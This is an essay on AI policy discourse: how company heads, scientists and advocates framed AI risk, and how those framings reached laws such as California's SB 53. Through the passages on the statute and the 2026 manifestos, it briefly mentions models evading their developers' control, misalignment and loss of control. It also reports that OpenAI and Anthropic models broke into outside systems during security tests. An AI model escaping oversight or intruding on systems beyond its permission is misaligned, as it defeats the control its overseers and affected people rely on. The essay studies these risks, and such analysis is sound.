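# How a few prominent voices set the categories of AI risk governance

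## What it means to set the categories of a risk

AI risk governance is the body of laws, technical standards and company policies through which governments and developers try to limit the harm that artificial intelligence does. For each of these, someone has to decide which harms developers must look for, how large a harm must be before it counts, and which systems are covered. Governments pay direct attention to a few prominent company leaders, senior scientists and advocates when they speak about AI risk. Some of the terms these people have used to describe the dangers now appear in statutes and company policies, but that alone does not show that they set the categories.

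California's Senate Bill 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, contains such a list. The act requires the largest developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models, which the act identifies by the computing power used to train them) to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The online legal archive AGORA reproduces the definition in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. A developer must therefore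 assess whether its model could help someone release a pathogen, but not whether it would put a hundred thousand clerks out of work.

The strength of the evidence may not explain why California's law covers some AI risks and leaves out job loss. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, adopts a classification from an international scientific report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In this classification, the evidence for some harms, including bias and privacy violations, is clear and established. The evidence for others is unclear but growing, and the California report lists large-scale labour market impacts in this class, along with AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Job loss was therefore in the same class of evidence as the dangers that California wrote into law,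 and the law also left out some of the best-documented harms. Severity is a better candidate explanation, since an engineered epidemic kills people directly and a slump in clerical work does not. But a legislature could choose to measure severity by something other than deaths per incident.

The choice also tends to last. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk".

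### The tools of policy-discourse analysis

Policy-discourse analysis is the study of how the language of speeches, reports and laws defines a problem and limits the answers people consider. Its practitioners use several overlapping concepts from different disciplines.

To frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient, and so promote a particular account of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it and what to do about it. This definition, from Entman's *Framing* (1993), is the one communication researchers cite most often. Entman illustrates it with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the researchers described one programme as certain to save 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When they described the same programme as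 one under which 400 would die, 22 percent did. In AI policy, a speech about terrorists using a chatbot to build a pathogen presents the model's capabilities as the cause and testing the model as the remedy, and omits the wages of the people who work alongside it. Entman holds that such omissions can matter as much as what a frame includes. He also warns that a frame a researcher finds in a text may not influence its readers.

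Carol Bacchi, a political theorist, works backwards from a policy to its implicit account of what needs changing, which she calls a problem representation (*Poststructuralism, Discourse and Problematization*, 2010). Every policy contains one because every policy proposes some change. For example, a campaign to get children moving treats childhood obesity as a problem of inactive children, while a ban on fast-food advertising during children's programmes treats it as a problem of aggressive advertisers. By the same reasoning, SB 53's duty to publish frameworks and report incidents represents the problem as a shortage of information about what a few developers are doing. Bacchi also asks what a representation assumes, how it arose, what it leaves out, what effects it has, and how people spread and defend it. She does not suppose that officials design these representations on purpose, and finding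 one does not make the policy mistaken. She accepts that some women may lack confidence in business, but criticises Irish guidelines that proposed to remedy this for leaving the competitive workplace unexamined.

Agenda-setting comes earlier in the process. It is influence over which issues decision-makers attend to before they choose what to do, and the usual reference is the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). The California report's advice to regulate AI early uses Kingdon's term "policy window", which means the short period in which an issue is open to action. The British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit is an example of agenda-setting in AI. The literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* notes that "frontier AI" was the summit's anchoring term. The term directed governments' attention to the most capable models before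 most governments had written any rules.

Maarten Hajer's concept of a discourse coalition describes the people who carry a framing. The methods paper *Discourse, framing and narrative* quotes his definition of it as a set of story lines, the actors who tell them and the practices in which they do so. The members need not want the same thing. A biosecurity official, a researcher who fears human extinction and a company with a tested model to sell can all repeat that a capable model might help a novice obtain a weapon.

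An epistemic community is a tighter group, which Haas (1992) defined as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of proof and a policy project. Governments turn to such networks when they are uncertain, especially when they regulate something for the first time and have no settled views. The researchers and policy staff who work on governing advanced AI partly fit this definition, since many of them believe that steering its effects on society is a top global priority. But Bommasani and colleagues report that experts reading the same evidence on AI-enabled attacks and loss of control disagree about whether the danger is months or decades away, so they hardly share beliefs about cause and effect.

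The broadest of the concepts is the sociotechnical imaginary. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, uses the term for "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) applies this definition to AI risk. If officials already picture a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything and will arrive whatever anyone does, they will treat preparing for it as a policy matter and dismiss the option of not building it as unrealistic.

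### Three claims that need different evidence

Writers on AI and power often conflate three claims: that a few people get most of the attention, that their terms enter the rules, and that the rules are worse as a result. Oldenburg and Papyshev come close to doing so. They compare one manifesto-style text from each of three camps: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on present harms. They set out to analyse how such narratives constrain government decisions, and they end by recommending a more pragmatic kind of regulation. Three texts can show how the camps frame AI, but not that a government adopted any of the framings. The evidence supports no more than Oldenburg and Papyshev's more careful claim that these narratives "have the potential"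 to enter policy-making.

Counting invitations, testimony, citations and press coverage can show whether a few people get most of the attention. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) uses computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, along with 57 interviews with AI professionals. It describes "framing contests" in which professionals, journalists and users promote competing accounts of what AI is and whether to slow it down. Frames in the paper's account change as they pass between groups, so it is risky to credit any one frame to a single famous speaker.

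Terms that get wide attention do not always end up in rules. Andreessen's manifesto had a large audience, but his phrase "techno-capital machine" does not appear in SB 53. An analyst needs drafts, dates and wording to show that someone's terms entered a rule.

Claiming that the rules got worse also requires a view of what the rules are for. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* offers one way to make that claim precise. A legal term usually stands in for some underlying goal, and "governance misspecification" occurs when the term no longer matches the goal. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary hardware soon exceeded it. Officials had to raise the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still stopped effectively limiting what rival states could buy. The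 rule failed because computers got faster, regardless of who had proposed the number.

A narrow category can also be a strength. Bommasani and colleagues cite seat belts, building codes and pesticide regulation as cases where rules aimed at particular harms served both innovation and public trust. A law that told developers to assess every conceivable harm would give them little practical guidance. Anyone who claims that prominent voices have made AI rules worse has to identify a harm that went unaddressed and show that a wider rule would have addressed it.

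### Four tests of influence

Haas calls the techniques for demonstrating expert influence "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher identifies the members of the community and their beliefs, traces what they did and when, looks for credible outcomes that their influence ruled out, and considers other explanations for the decision-makers' actions. This procedure suggests four tests of whether a framing shaped an AI rule. The framing must have come before the rule, its distinctive wording or numbers must reappear in the rule, documents must show a route by which it reached the drafters, and rival explanations, especially independent evidence, must account for the result less well. The California report and SB 53 are a convenient case for trying these tests because the records are public.

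Bills change as they move through a legislature, which complicates the question of whether the bill or the report came first. SB 53 dates from 7 January 2025, before the working group behind the report had issued anything. The group's draft report is dated 18 March and the final version 17 June. The Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May and the Assembly by 45 to 7 on 12 September, according to the California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the bill. An analysis by the California State Assembly mentions amendments that had gone into print only the week before. Each passage therefore has to be dated separately. The act's findings, the opening statements of purpose, refer to the report's "recent release", so at least that part of the text was written afterwards.

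The wording matches very closely. One finding repeats a principle of the report almost in full, including the phrase "robust and transparent evidence environment". Another lists AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in the same order as Bommasani and colleagues. Shared words like "safety" or "responsible" prove nothing, since everyone uses them.

The drafters evidently worked from the report, but what they left out is just as informative. The finding omits labour market impacts, which the report lists first. It keeps two of the report's three classes of risk, malicious use and malfunction, but drops systemic risks, the class that includes labour disruption. Elsewhere, the report names whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information-sharing as key instruments of transparency, and the matching finding omits third-party evaluations.

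The drafters, though, could have found the list of dangers in the international report, since the classification of evidence comes from there. Findings also impose no duties, and a legislature can take its preamble from one source and its operative definition from another. The origin of the definition of catastrophic risk therefore has to be traced separately.

The contacts behind the act are well documented. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the California report, the act's findings cite it, and Bengio, who led the international report, reviewed a draft of it. The Legislature's analysis lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sources. Research on regulatory capture, the bending of public rules towards the interests of the industry they govern, usually begins with contact of this kind, which shows only that influence was possible.

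Rival explanations make it harder to show that prominent voices set the categories. Bommasani and colleagues state that evidence on weapons and loss of control grew even between their draft and their final version. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. A legislator who had read only this material and never heard a famous scientist speak could reasonably have put biological weapons on the list. However, much of the evidence came from the companies' own reports, so it was not independent of the people whose influence is in question.

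The act may omit job loss for reasons other than the report's influence. The report excludes labour from its scope, and its authors say they focused on frontier models because they understood the governor to have asked for that. If they understood him correctly, an elected official had narrowed the subject before the scientists began writing. The legislature may also have thought that employment belonged in other laws. The report almost certainly influenced the act's findings, but its influence on the omission of job loss is only plausible.

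### The limits of the method

Comparing texts can show that a statute took a phrase from a report, but not why the drafters used it. They may have believed it, found it convenient, or wanted to reassure a governor who had vetoed an earlier AI bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The comparison also cannot show whether a danger is real. For example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon does not depend on who popularized the claim.

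It is also hard to tell what policy would have been without the experts' influence. Haas recommends comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not, and comparing policy before and after the community appeared. But there are few frontier AI laws to compare, and their drafters read one another's work, so hardly any jurisdiction can serve as a comparison free of that influence.

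Where analysts look can also bias their findings. Those who start from a statute and work backwards will always find a framing that won, because framings that lost leave little trace in statutes. To correct for this, analysts can search just as hard for laws that adopted other people's terms. They also need to read the wider body of law before concluding that it omits a harm, because another act may cover a harm that one act leaves out.

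## Who the prominent voices are and what danger each describes

An analyst testing whether a framing came before a rule needs a dated record of who described which danger. Among company heads, the record is fullest for Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whose firms build some of the most capable models. Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, which sells the chips that most developers use to train them. The senior scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Two American non-profits, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, organise open letters. Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University are prominent critics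 of how the others describe the problem.

These roles overlap. Hassabis is both a chief executive and a Nobel laureate. Bengio has led the international scientific report that California drew on and has also signed advocates' letters, so an official who cites him may be citing either a review of the evidence or a campaign's demand.

### The open letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. Elon Musk and Bengio were among the signatories, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In the letter, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces, the signatories asked whether people ought to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, to automate away all the jobs, to develop nonhuman minds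 that might replace them, and to risk losing control of civilization. They added that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed in May. Its single sentence read, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It left out propaganda and job loss, which the pause letter had listed beside loss of control. It also named no cause or remedy, so people who disagreed about both could sign it, and Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did. By Entman's definition, the statement supplied half a frame, namely the problem and, through the comparison with nuclear war, a way to judge its gravity.

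None of those three company heads had signed the pause letter. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, finds that 18 of 19 leading AI executives and investors did not sign it, and interprets this as a sign that they diverged from the dominant talk of safety at the time. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the extinction statement, a much graver warning that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, all among the 18, signed two months later. They more likely objected to the pause than doubted the danger.

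Gebru and three co-authors replied to the pause letter within days that the harms of AI were already present and came from the people and companies deploying it. Their examples were exploited workers, data taken on a massive scale, a surge in synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that societies should build resilience to accidents and misuse instead of organising policy around a superintelligence that escapes control.

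The advocates' demands have become stronger since 2023. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. In an accompanying comment quoted by Fortune (2025), Bengio warned of malicious use and of misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its designers did not intend. He also wanted the public to have "a much stronger say". Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about long-term risks, above all that machines more intelligent than people might take control from them.

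### The danger in the 2026 manifestos

In the summer of 2026, company heads published competing accounts of the danger from AI, partly to influence how the United States government would review new models. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* sorts them by what they think could go wrong. Amodei and a large group of laboratory employees fear that powerful capabilities will spread faster than companies or governments can contain them. Huang and Zuckerberg fear that a few gatekeepers will control AI. Altman tries to hold both positions. The contrast is useful, though the manifestos don't fit it neatly.

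Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for compulsory testing of large models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research and development that could accelerate the other three. He considers the cyber risk proven by Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, and thinks biological risks may soon follow, with serious risks from autonomous systems shortly after. He also discusses lasting job loss at length and calls it dangerous, but he leaves it to tax and employment policy and would let the government block a model only over the four risks he lists.

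Hassabis's list, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July), is nearly the same. He describes a cybersecurity problem that has already arrived, nuclear and biological threats that may soon emerge, and a coming need to keep control of systems that improve themselves. He also warns that companies and countries are in a race and that progress is outpacing anyone's understanding of the technology, a danger that no test of a single model could detect.

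That race was the main concern of "Pacing the Frontier", a petition of 28 July. More than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed it, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In the text, which thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories warn that capabilities may accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They say every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

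The similarity between these lists does not show that one author copied another. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during security tests, so by late July everyone had the same new evidence about hacking. The manifestos also cannot have shaped SB 53, which had named weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control the previous September. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass that act, and his four risks largely restate categories that were already law. Any influence on the act's list must have come from earlier statements. The main addition is automated research, which not all company heads treat mainly as a danger. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) made an automated AI researcher one of OpenAI's three main goals in *Built for broad benefit*, arguing that people will need AI's help to solve alignment. Fortune (2026) reports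 that by September Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was warning that neither the industry nor governments were ready for the risks of the acceleration that automated research would bring.

Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Zuckerberg signed on 10 August, makes the longest case against gatekeepers. The danger it describes is that superintelligence ends up with "a small number of individuals, businesses, governments, or AI itself". Zuckerberg had outlined the case two weeks earlier in the *Wall Street Journal*, where he asked whether a few institutions would control superintelligence or everyone would have it (Washington Examiner, *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026).

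In Zuckerberg's thought experiment, a person who alone had a superintelligent lawyer could win in court even when wrong on the merits, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now, because today's litigants have unequal resources. He reasons likewise that a single owner of a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost any system, whereas wide access would help people secure every system. He also treats loss of control as a question of who holds power, since a self-improving system might produce a hundred times more intelligence from each unit of electricity and so come to outweigh everyone else combined. His remedy is for people to direct most of the world's computing power towards their own goals.

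Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter of 24 July for which Huang gathered support, makes a narrower case. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and a developer who releases them lets anyone run and modify the model. The signatories, who include Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, admit that nobody can reliably trace or reverse modified versions. But they argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that reliance on a few of them creates "single points of failure". Google and OpenAI also sell closed models, and both companies' leaders had just warned about dangerous capabilities. The signatories fit Hajer's concept of a discourse coalition well, since it describes people with different aims who repeat one story line.

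In practice, Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In a post that Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei replies that in biology it may well help attackers more. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while defending a population takes years even in the best case. Zuckerberg answers that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a significant problem. He would restrict physical materials, speed up cures, and change course if harmful examples began to appear. Waiting for examples is reasonable if the early ones are small, but a poor plan if the first is a pandemic, which is the case Amodei has in mind. Amodei wants testing before release to settle the matter, but testing a model can measure only what it would add to an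 attacker's abilities, not how fast a health system would respond.

Amodei's post also doesn't fit neatly into the division that Axios draws. His primary concern is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to achieve permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. He ranks misuse of models and alignment problems second. In the June essay he had extended this fear of concentrated power to companies, citing the East India Company as a firm that took on the qualities of a state. He also denies ever having wanted a ban on open-weight models. Altman and Pachocki likewise oppose power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals", and in the same text they want the world to be able to slow development so that safety can keep pace. In July Altman argued in the *Financial Times* that no single country should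 dominate the technology, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg each name both dangers, but they disagree about whose power is the threat and what would reduce it. Amodei considers authoritarian states the most threatening holders of power and would deny them chips. Zuckerberg sees the threat in any laboratory that trains a powerful model and keeps it to itself, and he would distribute the technology. When Gebru and her co-authors named concentrated power as a danger in 2023, they meant the power of AI companies, presumably including Meta. An analyst who found the phrase "concentration of power" in a statute would therefore learn very little about whose framing had won.

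Each company head also describes a danger for which his own firm has something to offer. Meta plans to give billions of people personal agents, and Nvidia gains when more organisations build and run models. Anthropic sells closed models, and Amodei's post responds to accusations that the company was trying to protect its business. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in Zuckerberg's essay and none of "advertising", Meta's main source of income. None of this shows that the company heads are insincere. Amodei's testing rules would bind Anthropic too, and Zuckerberg concedes that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind agree that frontier models need outside scrutiny, although each proposes a different kind of regulator, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* sets out.

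### Studies of how these people write

Reading manifestos one at a time makes it easy for an analyst to pick convenient quotations. Some researchers have therefore coded groups of texts systematically, though all of them did so before the summer of 2026.

Pérez-Urbina looked for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology's ability to solve complex social problems. He began with 19 people: the heads and technology chiefs of leading AI companies and of Nvidia, partners at venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, and Zuckerberg and Musk. He found 32 of their essays, opinion pieces and book chapters from 2017 onwards. From these he took two texts by each of the seven people who had written most on the subject, 14 texts in all, dated 2017 to 2025.

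He then labelled individual sentences. A sentence that presents technology as the engine of progress, or offers a technical fix for a worry about AI, adds to a text's "pro" total. A sentence that admits a risk, or proposes a remedy that is not mainly technical, adds to its "anti" total. Some labels count double, and he adjusts the totals for the length of the text. From these he calculates two scores:

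- adherence = pro − anti
- balance = the smaller of the two totals ÷ (pro + anti)

In his worked example, a text with a pro total of 10 and an anti total of 5 has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third. It leans towards faith in technology but gives the other side a fair amount of room. Balance ranges from zero, for a completely one-sided text, to one half.

The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the scores varied so widely that Pérez-Urbina rejects the idea of a single bloc. Both of Andreessen's texts were extreme and one-sided in its favour, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were strongly against it. Five of the seven authors moved towards the doctrine over time, including Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whose text was balanced in 2020 and strongly favourable in 2025. In 13 of the 14 texts, the author admitted a risk and then managed,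 justified or resolved it in technology's favour. In his later essay, for example, Zuckerberg writes that the long-term answer to risks from scientific discovery is to speed science up.

The study has clear limits as evidence of who sets the categories of risk. Of the five company heads discussed here, only Altman and Amodei are in the sample. The scores measure confidence in technology, not which danger an author names, so a writer who fears pathogens could score the same as one who fears monopolies. The weights are one researcher's judgement, and he offers the scores as rough guides, not measures of anyone's beliefs. He also declines to make claims about effects on society, because establishing them would take empirical methods beyond the project's scope. He asserts in his introduction that this elite influences policy, but that is a premise of the study rather than a finding.

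Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison of three manifestos covers a wider range of opinion with much less text. They compare how each manifesto describes the future, the present social order, the role of science and technology, and people's power to change course. The most interesting result is that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Andreessen and DAIR all present the future as settled unless people adopt their remedy. MIRI's remedy is a global off-switch, Andreessen's is free markets, and DAIR's is community control of research.

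One text per camp is weak evidence for this, however. Pérez-Urbina found that two texts Altman published in the same year differed sharply, so a second document from any of the three camps might have changed the result. Bengio shares the institute's fear of losing control, but he asks for research into safe design and more public say, which is hardly fatalism. DAIR's text describes how its staff do research, including how they pay participants, so it is awkward to compare with two manifestos about the fate of civilization.

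*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) focuses more on government language. An issue is securitized when people come to treat it as a matter of security, which can justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The two researchers applied thirty codes to 25 "speech acts", meaning documents and public statements from American government bodies, technical organisations and the press. The technical organisations included the Center for AI Safety.

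Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found two ways of talking about security. The language of threat is used for an adversary and an urgent danger that justifies exceptional measures, while the language of risk is used for diffuse future harm that regulation and monitoring can help prevent. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used the language of risk. Technical organisations tended to describe a danger to humanity as a whole, which calls for cooperation between countries, whereas talk of national security tends to encourage competition. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer the language of risk because they expect it to produce more lasting and cooperative policy.

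The researchers' corpus is entirely American, and its press articles come only from CNN and the *New York Times*. "Security" was the most frequent code, with 1,367 occurrences, partly because the researchers chose government documents that discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. The count is therefore weak evidence of how often officials talk about AI in other terms.

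The distinction between threat and risk is still useful for reading the 2026 manifestos, because Amodei's July post describes both. He treats the Chinese Communist Party as an adversary and wants to withhold chips from it. He also warns about biological weapons, which anyone could use in an attack, and wants every sufficiently capable model tested, with China's cooperation if possible. A legislator could adopt either proposal without the other.

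## How a framing reaches lawmakers

Before the argument in a chief executive's essay shapes a law, someone usually has to turn it into a briefing, a staff memo, an expert report, a draft clause or a news story. To find out which routes matter most in the United States, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. Experts named agenda-setting as an important means of industry influence in 15 of the interviews, and advocacy, which includes private meetings and social events as well as formal lobbying, in 13. Influence over academic research came up in ten, control of information in nine, and news coverage and the status of company figures in seven each.

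The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics and think-tank employees. The researchers approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They showed each interviewee a table of possible mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some of the answers. The counts therefore show what informed outsiders believe about industry, not how often companies use a route or whether it ever changed a law. The study covers only industry, so describing the routes that scientists and advocates use requires other evidence.

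### Private briefings and hearings

At a briefing, a speaker tells a few officials what AI can do and what might go wrong. Interviewees described dinners, private meetings and information panels, and one said that elected officials feel obliged to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. An expert at a British think tank described company workshops that help policymakers decide which harms matter most. Officials leave with a list of harms and words to describe them. That list can be too short. For example, an AI ethics researcher complained that the focus on generated text and images leaves police, military and surveillance uses ignored.

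Personal standing makes these meetings easier to get. An employee of a European think tank said that elected officials like to be close to "the cool tech CEO", and an American economist thought one executive's many friendships were a main reason his company had more of a voice.

However, access to lawmakers often produces little action. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited company heads, scientists and advocates to closed sessions called AI Insight Forums. Wei and colleagues report that Schumer's top aide had left for a policy job at Microsoft, which then became the only company with two representatives at the first forum. In 2024 Schumer's bipartisan working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards. There was little follow-up, according to *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report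 published by ABC News.

Private meetings are also the hardest channel to study because they leave no text to compare with a statute. The speaker's public statements are a poor substitute because, as Wei and colleagues note, many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

### Funded fellows and advisers

Most congressional offices have few people who understand machine learning, so outside funders supply people with technical training and pay their salaries. These staff can write memos, suggest questions for hearings and comment on drafts.

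In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy is a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In September Politico had reported that people with links to effective altruism were helping to shape the AI plans of the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members count human extinction among the gravest risks. Critics in Washington and London feared that the network was drawing officials' attention away from harms AI was already causing.

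An academic told Wei and colleagues that some government roles have no budget or depend on outside money, and companies as well as philanthropists have paid for some of them. A fellow's effect on policy is hard to predict from who pays the salary. A former congressional staffer said that more technical expertise in an office sometimes makes it less likely to pursue "the most extreme" forms of regulation. If so, a foundation worried about extinction could fund fellows who make an office less likely to pursue such regulation.

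The reporting established who paid whom and where the fellows worked. To show that a fellow had influence, a researcher would need a memo or draft clause the fellow wrote, and some idea of what the office would have done otherwise. Offices that ask for an AI fellow are probably already interested in AI, so comparing them with offices that have none would exaggerate the fellow's effect.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors study the community from which many such advisers come, including its web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities recruit people and teach them what to treat as knowledge, and that members then spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. Such a study can explain why advisers in different offices use the same terms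 and trust the same sorts of evidence. It covers the first step of the procedure that Haas recommends, which is to identify a community and its beliefs. It does not trace those beliefs into a statute or give a comparable account of others who advise the same offices, such as lawyers and economists.

### Expert bodies and public comments

The influence of expert bodies is much easier to trace, as the passages that SB 53 shares with the California report show. Scientists contribute research and judgement, and the body publishes a classification of risks that a drafter can copy. An expert body's main weakness is that it answers the question a government has asked. A second weakness is that it depends on a field that industry helps to fund. Wei and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that universities lack the computing power to study large models and so rely on companies for it, which favours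 research the companies find useful. A company does not have to change anyone's mind to benefit. According to the former staffer, it can support people whose sincere beliefs "happen to line up with theirs".

Expert language can also exclude people. The British interviewee worried that companies turn a political question, in which many groups have a stake, into a technical one. The former staffer compared arguing with companies over technical details to arguing with the military over its own statistics, which the military knows better and can produce more easily.

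If companies win by swamping officials with technical material, the effect should show in written submissions. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in public comments in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. American agencies usually have to invite such comments before they make a rule, and they often do so when they are only gathering information. The researchers collected 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related requests and used a language model to extract the sources cited. When tested against comments marked by hand, the model found about 90 percent of the citing sentences, and about 18 percent of the sentences it returned were wrong.

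When the researchers controlled for comment length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. Only one of the 17 experts interviewed in 2024 mentioned information overload, which is consistent with this conclusion.

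The study measures what people submitted, though, not what officials did with it. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. They also excluded 10,452 short comments, about four-fifths of them from individuals, so their results describe organisations far better than the public. A company whose chief executive can call the White House also has little reason to put its best arguments in a public comment.

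### Draft bills

Someone who hands a legislator a finished draft supplies the definitions as well as the argument. Three advocacy groups were the sources of SB 53. Companies write drafts too. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise a leaked bill it had drafted after safety advocates objected to it. The former staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company might want to do this because a law requiring what it already does would spare it new costs and make its competitors catch up.

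Small edits to legislation can have as much effect as a whole bill. Interviewees described attempts to weaken the European Union's AI Act by widening an exemption for open-source models and by raising the compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Such edits suit the tests of influence well because a researcher can date them and match them to the final text.

A draft can still fail for reasons unrelated to its content. In the United States, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the leaders of each chamber largely control which ones reach a vote. A bill that never reaches a vote doesn't change the law, though its text is still a clear record of what its drafters wanted.

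### Lobbying and campaign money

The number of American lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. In 2023, 77 percent of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with industry. Companies also hire former officials. Cédric O, once France's minister for digital affairs and known as a critic of the technology industry, joined the French developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company. Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how much such hires mattered in American AI policy.

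These figures don't show what the lobbyists asked for, but the interviews suggest it was mostly fewer rules. A congressional staffer said that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and other interviewees described companies warning that rules would make the United States lose an arms race with China. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views. One expert said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. The firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have since backed a super PAC, a campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that the super PAC has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the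 industry.

Birhane and colleagues also made the most detailed catalogue of such tactics, with 27 mechanisms in five categories. These include lobbying, bribery, sponsoring research, hyping technology and playing down its harms. To test the catalogue, the researchers applied it to 100 news articles and found 249 instances of capture mechanisms. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

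The choice of articles strongly affected these results. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles that the researchers drew at random from a collection experts had built in a private forum. It appeared in only 3 percent of the other 75, which the researchers selected through a systematic search of Reuters stories published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The categories were also hard to apply. Two people labelled each article independently, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion.

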